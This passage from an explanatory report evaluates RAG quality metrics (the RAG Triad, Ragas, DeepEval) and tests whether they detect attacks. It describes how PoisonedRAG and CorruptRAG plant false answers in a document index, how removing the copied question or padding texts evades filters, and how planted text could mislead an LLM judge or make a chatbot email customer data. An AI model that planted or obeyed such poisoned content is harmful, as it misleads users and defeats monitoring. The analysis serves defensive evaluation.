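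Before paying for such a defence, a firm can assume that an attacker already has the whole prompt and ask what they could do with it. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads the prompt learns only the limit if the bank's payment system enforces it, but if only the model enforces it, the bank has a serious flaw even if the prompt never leaks. The investment firm can judge its own 11 leaks in the same way. They are a minor finding if the prompt only describes the assistant's tone, but a serious one if it contains the rules the model uses to decide which employees may read board papers, and hiding the prompt better would not fix that.

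## How TruLens computes the RAG Triad

The RAG Triad, which OWASP recommended for spotting injected answers, was originally built to find ordinary mistakes. TruEra, which made AI monitoring tools, introduced the triad in July 2023 as part of TruLens, its open-source library for evaluating LLM applications. Snowflake (2024), a cloud data company, announced in May 2024 that it had agreed to buy TruEra's monitoring platform. Snowflake has kept TruLens open source and continues to develop it.

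When a RAG application gives a bad answer, its developer needs to know which step went wrong. According to TruEra, the retriever may fetch nothing useful, the model may add claims that the passages don't support, or the model may give a well-supported answer that doesn't address the question. Comparing the answer with a correct one would reveal the mistake but not its cause, and few companies have correct answers for everything their staff might ask. The triad needs only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and an LLM judge compares each pair.

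### One question, scored three ways

Suppose an analyst asks the investment firm's assistant, "What was ACME's operating cash flow last quarter, and why did it change?" The retriever returns three passages, and the model writes an answer of five sentences. (The details are invented.)

By default, the judge rates on a scale from 0 to 3, and TruLens converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1. A single rating can give only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Developers can change the scale. This example uses 0 to 2, so that a middling passage scores 0.5.

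For context relevance, the judge reads each passage separately alongside the question:

| Passage | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results, with the cash flow and the reasons for the change | 2 | 1 |
| Earnings announcement that mentions strong cash flow but gives no figure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Press release about ACME's new head office | 0 | 0 |

The context relevance is the mean, (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

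For groundedness, TruLens splits the answer into sentences and drops any without factual content, such as greetings. The judge then compares each remaining sentence with all the passages together:

| Claim in the answer | Supported? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ACME's operating cash flow was $42 million. | Yes | 1 |
| That was $4 million more than in the previous quarter. | Yes | 1 |
| Customers paid their bills sooner. | Yes | 1 |
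| ACME also held less stock. | Yes | 1 |
| Management expects a further rise next quarter. | No | 0 |

The groundedness is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The judge must also say where in the passages it found support for each claim, or that it found none. This record is more useful to the developer than the score because it shows that the forecast is the problem.

For answer relevance, the judge rates the whole answer once against the question, without seeing the passages. The answer gives both the figure and the reasons, so it gets 2 out of 2, which is a score of 1.

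### Which part of the system a low score points to

Confident AI's *Using the RAG Triad for RAG evaluation*, a guide to the company's own testing tool, DeepEval, matches each low score to the settings a developer should change:

| Low score | Likely source | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Retriever | Length of the passages, number fetched, or the model that converts text into numbers for searching |
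| Groundedness | Generator (the model that writes the answer) | Use a different model or train it further |
| Answer relevance | Generator | Give clearer instructions or better examples in the prompt |

In the ACME example, the groundedness score of 0.8 reflects an error by the generator, which added a forecast that none of the passages contains. The context relevance score of 0.5 is lower but probably harmless, because the first passage answers the whole question. Three passages that each scored 0.5 would have the same mean, but possibly none of them would contain the answer. The highest passage score would distinguish these cases, and TruLens lets developers use it instead of the mean.

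A TruLens tutorial shows how the mean can be low even when the retriever works well. The application has eight short texts, several of which mention different kinds of waves, and always fetches four. One test question asks which wave of coffee culture Starbucks represents. Only three texts discuss this, so at least one of the four fetched will be of little use, and even a perfect retriever cannot get a perfect mean.

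Context relevance will also be low if the firm never uploaded a document that answers the question. A developer may then blame the retriever, but no change to it can fix the problem. A retriever that finds nothing useful may also lower groundedness, because the model may answer from its training instead, so it makes sense to check context relevance first.

A high context relevance score also doesn't show that the retriever found everything the answer needed. If it had missed a passage explaining that most of ACME's increase came from a one-off tax refund, the passages it did find would score just as well. Context recall is the usual measure of missing material, but it requires a correct answer to compare against. *ragR* (2026) describes a package of evaluation tools for the programming language R that includes context recall and stores a reference answer with each question.

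### Ragas and DeepEval use similar names for different formulas

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a rival set of scores two months after the triad. They also measure the relevance of the context and of the answer, and call groundedness "faithfulness". A language model breaks the answer into a set of statements S and finds the subset V that the context supports. The faithfulness score is then

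F = |V| / |S|,

or the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements. For the ACME answer this also gives 4/5, or 0.8, if the model splits the answer into the same five claims. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of the tool's current documentation, still gives this formula.

Answer relevance works quite differently. Ragas shows the model only the answer and has it write n questions that the answer would fit. It then converts these questions and the user's real question into embeddings, the lists of numbers that many retrievers also use, and measures how similar they are:

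AR = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)],

where q is the real question, q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If three generated questions have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 to the real one, the answer relevance is 0.85. An answer that gave ACME's cash flow without the reasons would lead the model to write questions about the figure alone, so the similarity should fall. A score of 0.85 here does not mean the same as 0.85 from a TruLens judge, because with some embedding models even unrelated sentences have similarities well above zero.

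Ragas and TruLens scores can differ most on context relevance. Ragas has a model extract the sentences needed to answer the question, then divides their number by the total number of sentences in the context. If the retriever returns one passage of ten sentences and only one of them answers the question, the Ragas score is 0.1. Under the default TruLens instructions, the same passage should get the top rating, a score of 1, because it contains the answer.

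Both results are valid. Ragas penalises surplus text because long passages cost more to process and models often make worse use of them, while TruLens checks whether each passage is useful. A developer who cut the document into shorter passages might raise the Ragas score a lot without changing the TruLens score.

DeepEval's faithfulness metric differs on a more important point, although Confident AI calls faithfulness and groundedness "100% the same thing". It counts the claims that the context does not contradict, according to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The invented ACME forecast contradicts nothing in the three passages, so DeepEval could score the answer 1, while TruLens and Ragas score it 0.8.

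Judged by faithfulness alone, the application in the biomedical study did best when the model received no retrieved passages, because an answer then had almost nothing to contradict. Average faithfulness was 0.978 without passages and between 0.893 and 0.902 with them.

### How often the judges agree with people

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, two people chose the better of two answers or contexts. Ragas gave the higher score to the one they chose 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT directly for a score from 0 to 10, its scores matched people's choices less often on all three measures.

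The faithfulness comparison was fairly easy, though, because only one of the two answers came from a model that had read the page. The test shows that Ragas can distinguish a well-supported answer from a much worse one, but not that it would detect one invented forecast among five claims. Es and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* tested the TruLens judges on larger datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. Precision is the share of items accepted by the judge that were actually relevant or supported. Recall is the share of all relevant or supported items that the judge accepted. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the correct labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

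| Score | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | TREC-DL (search results rated by people) | 51% | 87% | 0.48 |
| Groundedness | LLM-AggreFact (claims checked against documents) | 78% | 85% | 0.54 |
| Answer relevance | HotpotQA (questions with known answers) | 99% | 66% | 0.61 |

Human raters found about half of the passages that the judge called relevant to be irrelevant. Many of these errors were probably small, because the judge came within one point of the human rating 89% of the time on the original scale from 0 to 3, and the test treated 1 as irrelevant and 2 as relevant. A developer can put some trust in a large difference between two retrievers, but not in the judge's rating of a single borderline passage.

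The 99% precision for answer relevance is less impressive than it looks. Snowflake made the wrong answers by pairing questions with the answers to other questions, which are easy to reject. Even so, the judge also rejected about a third of the correct answers. (The kappa of 0.61 seems to belong to an earlier version of the judge. The listed precision and recall imply about 0.65.)

Snowflake compared its TruLens groundedness judge with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained specifically to check claims. The TruLens judge had higher precision and recall, while MiniCheck had a slightly higher kappa, 0.55 against 0.54. Snowflake was testing its own product, although it used public data and published the prompts.

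The groundedness judge's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports that the first version of the judge had a precision of 62%. A program then rewrote the prompt, keeping the same model, to add a warning against false positives and advice to consider indirect evidence. The number of unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepted fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while the number of supported claims that it wrongly rejected rose from 561 to 624. Updating TruLens may therefore change a firm's groundedness scores even if its assistant stays the same. Snowflake's results are for GPT-4o and may not apply to GPT-5 nano, the smaller model that the TruLens tutorial uses as its judge.

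### Newer judges still miss unsupported claims

Tests of newer models have had mixed results. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and a Ragas judge running on GPT-5.1 scored the faithfulness of 50 answers. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at least 0.77 with the judge's. The judge's scores were on average 0.02 and 0.06 higher than the two experts' scores. This is good agreement for ranking answers, but 50 answers to questions from standard datasets are too few to show how often a judge misses a rare error.

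Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, compared Claude Fable 5.1 as a judge with one human annotator on questions about geography. They agreed on 85% of labels, with a kappa of 0.69. Agreement was lowest on trap questions, which contain a false premise. Snowflake had found that LLM judges tend to be more lenient than people, but in this study the judge gave the harsher label in 65% of the disagreements. A firm therefore needs to check the direction of its own judge's errors before correcting for them.

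Most recent comparisons of groundedness detectors use LLM-AggreFact, the collection on which Snowflake tested its judge. It combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported, including RAGTruth, which contains answers from RAG systems. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the usual measure, balanced accuracy:

BAcc = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

TP is the number of supported claims the detector accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The formula averages the detector's accuracy on supported claims with its accuracy on unsupported ones. A detector that accepts everything scores 50%, however few unsupported claims there are. *GauntletScore* (2026) explains that the public leaderboard averages this figure over the eleven datasets.

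Two detectors can have the same balanced accuracy and make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Astra with Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. People had labelled 60.0% of the claims as supported. Jev called 58.4% supported and Astra 49.7%. Together with the overall accuracies, these figures are enough to calculate the two middle rows of the table:

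| | Jev | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Supported claims accepted | 82% | 73% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 77% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy, all claims pooled | 79.3% | 79.6% |

Jev has higher overall accuracy and Astra has higher balanced accuracy, but neither difference matters much. The kinds of errors they make matter more to a firm. Astra misses 14% of unsupported claims, compared with 23% for Jev, but it raises more false alarms.

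False alarms are a bigger problem in a good product, where a smaller share of claims is unsupported than the 40% in this test. Suppose the investment firm's assistant makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. At the rates in the table, Astra would catch 43 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 250 supported ones. Jev would catch 38 and wrongly flag about 170. Only about one in seven of Astra's flags would be correct. The claims in LLM-AggreFact may be harder to judge than those of an office assistant, so the firm's results could be better, but it would have to label some of its own answers to find out.

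### People also overlook single errors

Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the human labels. Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right. Because many datasets give only one label per summary, the researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately. They calculated two scores per summary, the lowest sentence score and the mean. If annotators require the source to support every sentence, their labels should follow the lowest score more closely than the mean.

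The labels followed the mean more closely than the lowest score for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Unreliable models could produce the same pattern, since one wrong verdict changes the lowest score more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked the models' verdicts by hand and found error rates low enough to rule out that explanation.

They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in a part of LLM-AggreFact that excludes summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A person reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In the CNN and Daily Mail part, such summaries made up only 2% of those labelled faithful. The reviews were small, but they suggest that LLM-AggreFact sometimes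 penalises a detector for finding a real error. A detector could also rank higher by accepting the same unsupported sentences that the annotators accepted.

The mean that TruLens reports has the same weakness. If one claim is unsupported, groundedness is 0.8 for an answer with five claims and 0.95 for an answer with twenty. The longer answer scores higher even if its unsupported claim is the cash flow figure that the analyst will use.

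A firm could instead fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim, but it would then reject many fully supported answers because of the judge's false alarms. Astra accepts 73% of supported claims. If its errors were independent, it would accept all five claims in a fully supported answer only about 21% of the time (0.73^5), and the firm would reject 79% of such answers. It may be more practical to have the judge flag the lowest-scoring claims and a person check those that matter most, such as figures and forecasts.

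### Claims, long passages, refusals and thresholds

The score also depends on where the tool divides the answer. According to its current documentation, TruLens splits the answer into sentences, while Ragas has a model write shorter statements. If the assistant had put its last three claims about ACME into one sentence, the answer would have three parts instead of five. The judge might rate the long sentence 1 out of 2, which would give a groundedness of 0.83, or 0 out of 2, which would give 0.67. Splitting can also make a sentence unclear. If the judge is shown only "That was $4 million more than in the previous quarter", nothing indicates what "that" refers to.

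Shorter claims make it easier to find a small error. Zhang and colleagues found that people also accept individual sentences that contain an unsupported part. But more claims give the judge more chances to make a mistake and cost more to check. TruLens gives the judge all the retrieved text with every claim, so for 20 claims and 8,000 words of passages, the judge reads about 160,000 words.

Long passages may also make the judge less accurate. Es and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often had trouble choosing the important sentences, especially from longer contexts. They did not measure the effect, and newer models probably cope better. A firm can check whether groundedness scores change when it adds irrelevant passages to questions it has already scored.

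Refusals are hard to score for groundedness because they make no factual claim about the subject. By default, TruLens counts "I don't know" as fully grounded, so an assistant that refused every question would have a groundedness of 1. Its answer relevance would be 0, since the judge's instructions give refusals the lowest rating. TruLens also has a version of the groundedness score in which the judge first checks whether the passages could have answered the question. If they could, the refusal gets a low score.

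The tutorial uses this version, and its second test question shows why it helps. The question asks about the climate challenges facing Starbucks, but the eight texts discuss heat waves and Starbucks separately and never connect them. An assistant is right to say so, and its answer would get full marks for groundedness but still score 0 for answer relevance. A developer who looked only at answer relevance might change the prompt to discourage refusals, which would make the model more likely to invent a connection.

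The tool must also recognise refusals. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a hallucination classifier did not treat phrases like "the provided excerpt does not contain" as refusals. The researchers found two such cases in a small sample of answers. Careful assistants often refuse this way, so a tool with this fault would penalise them for it.

To use the scores as a pass-or-fail test, a developer must choose a threshold. MLflow, an open-source tool that can run the TruLens judges, passes any score of at least 0.5 by default. The ACME answer would pass on all three scores, with context relevance at exactly 0.5. An answer with half its claims unsupported would also pass for groundedness.

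MLflow's documentation also gives an example with a threshold of 0.7. The ACME answer's groundedness of 0.8 would still pass. But relevance is a single rating, by default from 0 to 3, and only the top rating would pass, because a 2 gives a score of 0.67. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would not change which single ratings pass, because none gives a score between 0.33 and 0.67.

A sensible threshold depends on which is worse, letting a bad answer through or blocking a good one. The investment firm might have people label a few hundred real answers as good or bad, then check how many bad answers each threshold lets through and how many good ones it blocks. It would probably want a higher threshold for an assistant that quotes figures to traders than for one that explains the holiday policy.

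### Whether good scores rule out hallucination

TruLens' *The RAG Triad* claims that satisfactory scores give confidence that an application is "free from hallucination", and TruEra claims the same for an application that scores high on all three metrics. Both add that the application is free of hallucination only "up to the limit of its knowledge base", meaning that its answers will be accurate if the documents are.

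The judges' error rates are a reason to doubt the stronger claim. An answer can get a perfect groundedness score because the judge missed an unsupported claim, which happened in 23% of cases with Jev and 14% with Astra. An average over many answers is a more reliable sign of whether the application is improving, but some answers can be seriously wrong even when the average is high.

Even with a perfect judge, the claim holds only if the source documents are accurate. Suppose ACME's quarterly results list its operating cash flow as $42 million, a typo for $24 million. The retriever fetches the results, and the assistant repeats the figure. All three scores are 1 because the passage is relevant, and the answer matches it and addresses the question. The judge has no other source to compare the figure with. Snowflake itself notes that an incorrect answer can still count as perfectly relevant.

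Documents that were accurate when written can cause the same problem. ACME's 2024 announcement might correctly describe that year's cash flow as a record, and the 2025 results might report a higher figure. Neither document contains an error, but if the retriever finds only the announcement, the assistant will give the old record as the current one and again get full marks.

Groundedness measures whether the passages support a claim, not whether it is true, so a false claim can score high and a true one can score low. If the model adds from its training that ACME has its headquarters in Chicago, and this is true but not in the passages, groundedness falls. In a law firm or a bank that may be the right result, because staff can't check a claim that has no source.

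The scores are therefore most useful for TruEra's original purpose, finding the step that caused a bad answer. To check whether answers are true, the firm would have to compare a sample of them with a source outside the index, such as ACME's official filings.

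## What groundedness scores catch and miss when documents are poisoned

The typo in ACME's results was an accident, but an attacker who can add a document to the index can cause the same failure on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning. A poisoned document can just state something false, without any instructions for the model, and the application may repeat it to anyone who asks. OWASP recommended the RAG Triad for spotting malicious answers, so it matters whether the scores would reveal this kind of attack.

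### How PoisonedRAG plants a false answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack that much of the later research builds on. The attacker chooses a question that users are likely to ask and a false answer to it. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. For the attack to work, the retriever must return the planted text for that question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to give the false answer (the generation condition).

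Each planted text has one part for each condition. To meet the generation condition, the attacker asks a language model for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, then checks that a model reading only this passage gives that answer. Zou and colleagues needed about two tries per passage on average. To meet the retrieval condition, the attacker copies the question to the front of the passage, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The attacker can do both without access to the application's index, retriever or model.

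Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three databases:

| Database | Clean texts | Attack success with PaLM 2 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked replies by hand on Natural Questions, the success rates for this attack were at most 5 percentage points lower.

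Both parts of the planted text contributed to the attack's success. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with only the question planted and 69% of the time with only the false passage.

The attack is less impressive than the size of the databases suggests, because the application gave the model only five texts per question. On Natural Questions, about 96% of those texts were planted, so the model's input contained almost nothing that contradicted the false answer.

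### What later tests found

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found results consistent with this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested 13 attacks on 15 datasets. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 11% of the time after they added more texts containing the correct answers. But a company may not get this protection, because it probably has one refund policy, not dozens of pages that repeat it.

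CorruptRAG, a newer attack, can work even when correct texts outnumber the planted ones. Its planted text acknowledges that many older sources give the correct answer but claims that the latest data has replaced it. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested one version on 921 questions, using GPT-5-mini and one planted text per question. For every question, the ten passages retrieved before the attack included at least one with the correct answer. The attack still succeeded 81.9% of the time against ordinary RAG.

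The attack succeeded only 24.4% of the time against a design in which the model uses code to examine a much larger set of documents on the topic piece by piece. Without an attack, this design and the less resistant design both answered about 92% of questions correctly, so the difference in resistance was not due to one being worse at using documents. In three of the four designs Korn tested, CorruptRAG's advantage over a plain false statement came mostly from its wording, not from being easier to retrieve.

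Attackers can also spread a false claim over several documents, each of which supports it without looking malicious by itself (*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, 2026).

Many defences filter the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, suspected that tests had made this too easy, because a filter can do well against PoisonedRAG just by noticing the copied question. They deleted the question from the planted texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts, but the filters missed more of them:

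| Filter | Planted texts missed, with question | Planted texts missed, without question | Clean texts wrongly flagged (with, without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check for the copied question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |

The simple check did better than RAGuard until the question was removed, though it is not a serious defence. TrustRAG performed best here, but it wrongly flagged 66.5% of clean texts in a financial database. When Kumar and Sahaym used shuffled words to pad planted medical texts to a normal length, TrustRAG missed 82.7% of them. These tests used only 40 questions per database, so the exact rates are uncertain.

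Detectors built to find injected instructions are even less suitable. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that one such detector caught 0.7% of 300 PoisonedRAG passages, down from 14.3% before its developers trained it to recognise injections. The passages contain no instructions, so training the model to look for instructions made it less likely to flag them.

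### A false refund rule that passes all three scores

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, with a receipt, and its chatbot answers customers from an internal wiki. Someone with access to the wiki adds a page saying that customers have 180 days and need no receipt. When a customer asks how long they have to return a jacket and whether they need the receipt, the retriever fetches the planted page, and the chatbot answers that the customer has 180 days and needs no receipt.

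| Score | What the judge finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | The page answers the question | 1 |
| Groundedness | The page states both claims in the answer | 1 |
| Answer relevance | The answer covers both parts of the question | 1 |

The scores are high because the attack depends on the same properties the scores measure. A text that closely matches the question is easy to retrieve and also looks relevant to the judge. If the model takes its answer from that text, the answer is grounded. The false answer is also on topic because the attacker chose it to fit the question.

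The scores might not change if the retriever also returned the real policy. The TruLens judge checks each answer against all the passages together, so it could find support for "180 days" on one page and for "30 days" on the other, and give both the false answer and the correct one the top score.

A developer could add a check for passages that contradict each other, but most of the passages may support the attacker's answer. One filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested looks for the largest group of passages that agree. It missed 93.5% of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 45.8% of the clean ones, probably because the planted texts agreed with one another and the correct passage disagreed with them.

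Resisting the attack can lower the groundedness score. If every retrieved passage names Tim Cook and the model correctly answers "Sam Altman" from its training, no passage supports that answer. The correct answer would then score 0 and the false one 1.

### How the scores respond to other attacks

The table extends the example to other attacks on the shop's chatbot. "Reasoned" means the entry follows from how the scores work, and "measured" means an experiment tested something similar.

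| Attack | Context relevance | Groundedness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false refund rule | High (reasoned) | High (measured with a similar check) | High (reasoned) |
| Off-topic hijack: the answer advertises another shop | Low, unless the planted page also discusses refunds (reasoned) | Low, unless the planted page contains the advertisement's claims (reasoned) | Low (reasoned) |
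| Leaked system prompt, after a user asks for it | Low (reasoned) | Low, because the prompt is not among the passages (reasoned) | High (reasoned) |
| Leaked document, after a user asks about its contents | High (reasoned) | High (reasoned) | High (reasoned) |
| Harmful tool call behind a normal answer | High (reasoned) | High (reasoned) | High (reasoned) |

OWASP's recommendation best fits the off-topic hijack. Answer relevance is the most useful score for detecting it, because an attacker can make the planted page relevant to the customer's question and include the advertisement's claims in it, but the answer still won't address the question.

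The low scores for a leaked system prompt are a weaker signal, because an ordinary question about something missing from the wiki can also lower both scores.

When the application leaks a document, the scores are high because it did what the user asked. The triad doesn't include the user's permissions, so an accurate summary of a board paper gets the same scores whether the user is a director or an analyst who isn't allowed to see it.

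The triad also leaves out tool calls. If a planted page makes the chatbot email a customer's address to a stranger and then answer the refund question correctly, the judge receives only an ordinary question, passage and answer. EchoLeak could probably have passed too, because an image address contains no factual claim for the judge to check.

*Building a Security and Reliability Evaluation Suite for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that security measures in TruLens generally require custom code. Its suite combined a groundedness check with other monitors, but hidden instructions in retrieved passages still influenced answers. The paper does not report how often this happened.

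### Tests of support checks as attack detectors

No published study appears to have measured how well the whole triad detects attacks. The closest is *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a check similar to groundedness. It used a small model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to compare each retrieved document with the answer. The test ran 50 questions with clean documents, then again with 30% of the documents altered, which gave about 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones.

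| Detector | Poisoned cases caught | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support check alone | 0 of 15 | 1 of 85 |
| Suspicious text detector alone | 8 of 15 | 2 of 85 |
| Full system, which also compares documents with each other | 6 of 15 | 0 of 85 |

When Giri and colleagues tested one kind of alteration at a time, the full system caught all 15 documents with an added instruction. It caught 8 of 15 with an added contradiction, 3 of 15 with misleading qualifications, and none of the 15 with a swapped name or number, the alteration that the false refund rule most resembles. The system caught the added instructions mostly by searching for typical phrases and checking for contradictions inside a document, not by comparing the answer with its sources.

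These results are good evidence that support is a poor sign of honesty, but the samples are too small to give a precise detection rate. Catching none of 15 is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 20%. Giri and colleagues also counted a miss whenever the altered document was the one meant to answer the question, even if the retriever did not return it. They did not check whether the model repeated the false claim, so some of the misses may have been correct answers.

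The number of false alarms depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. With Qwen 3.5 instead of Llama 3.3, the full system wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean cases, because Qwen's cautious phrasing lowered the support scores. A firm that switched models might therefore get a burst of false alarms.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind the benchmark of 13 attacks, tests a check that treats high support, rather than low support, as a sign of poisoning. After a user reports a wrong answer, a model called SELF-RAG flags every text that supports that answer. This caught all of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions and 93% on HotpotQA, but it also flagged 85% and 22%, respectively, of the clean texts it examined. High support was the better clue, but only because somebody already knew that the answer was wrong.

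### Planted text that misleads the judge

Text that manipulates the application may also manipulate an LLM judge, which is why AgentDojo avoids such judges. The judges for context relevance and groundedness read the retrieved passages, where an attacker could plant instructions to give high scores. The judge for answer relevance reads only the question and the answer, so planted instructions would reach it only if the chatbot repeated them.

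*Who Taught the Lie?* provides indirect evidence from a test of RAGForensics, which uses a language model to identify the planted texts behind a wrong answer. RAGForensics missed none of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. It missed 54 to 87% of the texts from four attacks meant to make the application refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to instructions in the texts that misled the language model.

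That explanation may be incomplete. Another attack also instructed the application, in this case to give a particular false answer, and RAGForensics missed none of those texts. Perhaps the judge is worse at connecting a text with a refusal than with a specific false claim. The attackers had not written any of these texts to fool a judge, so an attack designed to do that might escape detection more often.

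The LLMail-Inject contest, where some teams got past an LLM judge, supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows how often an attacker could raise a triad score. A firm could test this by keeping the question and answer fixed, inserting text addressed to the judge into one passage, and checking whether the scores rise.

Judging with a different model might help, since an attack that works on the chatbot may not work on the judge. A small classifier like the one Giri and colleagues used has no instructions to override, but an attacker can still look for wording that it misjudges.

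### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If p is the share of answers that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)].

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary answers. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real.

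These assumptions are generous. No test has shown that triad scores catch 90% of attacks, and most products probably face fewer than one attack per 1,000 answers. At one attack per 100,000 answers, only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the original attack rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of ordinary answers.

A small test cannot establish a rate that low. The full system in *Trustworthy RAG* wrongly flagged none of 85 clean cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use. A firm could not use those evaluations to estimate how many alarms its staff would have to check.

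An answer wrongly flagged as a security problem may still be a bad answer, so checking it is not always a waste of staff time. But if a shop blocked every flagged answer, 5% of its ordinary customers would get no reply.

### The best case for using the scores

Unlike a filter that looks for hostile wording, the triad measures the effect on the answer, so it can reveal a crude hijack however the attacker phrased it. If an email like the one used in EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's classifier, had made an assistant advertise a product, the triad could still have flagged the answer as off topic.

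Many developers already compute groundedness scores to monitor quality, so using them for security takes little extra work. They can score every answer without a list of known attacks. Speed can be a problem if the customer has to wait for the result. *Trustworthy RAG* reports that its checks added about 15 seconds per answer on an ordinary processor, and predicts that graphics processors would cut this to under two.

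The scores are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for blocking answers. One low score means little, but if relevance drops in many answers that use the same new document, someone should read that document. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents the three scores with a verdict on each claim, so that people who don't program can trace an unsupported statement. After a customer reports the wrong refund rule, staff could use the same record to find the planted page.

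More specialised tools do this better. *Who Taught the Lie?* introduces RAGOrigin, which scores each text on how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question, and how much it increases the probability of the wrong answer. Against PoisonedRAG, it missed almost none of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and flagged about 1% of the clean texts it examined. It takes around two seconds, but only works after someone has reported the wrong answer.

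### What checks of source and permission add

The chatbot's answer to the refund question needs to come from a source that is allowed to set the rule. The shop could let the chatbot answer refund questions only from pages that the policy team owns, so the planted wiki page would never reach the model. The shop could also store the 30-day limit in a database and have ordinary code insert it into answers.

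The other attacks in the table call for checks that don't depend on whether the answer is relevant or grounded. The retriever should apply the user's permissions before it returns a document, and the email tool should refuse addresses that the shop hasn't approved.

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) lists several measures against poisoned documents, including access limits, validation of new documents, and evaluation with tools such as Ragas. Like OWASP's list, it covers which measures might help but not how much each one does. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that screens documents before they enter the index and then ranks the retrieved ones by a trust score.

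Knowing which pages an answer used can also make the alarms more useful. Suppose every attack comes through a page that nobody has reviewed, but only 2% of ordinary answers use such pages. If the shop investigates alarms only for answers that use unreviewed pages, it still catches 90 attacks in 100,000 answers with the detector from the earlier calculation. False alarms fall from 4,995 to about 100, so nearly half of the alarms it investigates would be real.

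There is little evidence on how well trust scores work in practice. Kumar and Sahaym added one to their filter, but in their data the source alone was enough to separate planted texts from clean ones, so they do not count the result as evidence of detection. Real sources are harder to separate. An employee allowed to edit the official refund page, or a criminal with that employee's stolen password, would pass every check of source and permission. The shop could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to the page.

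## Singapore's Starter Kit, a test plan for a whole application

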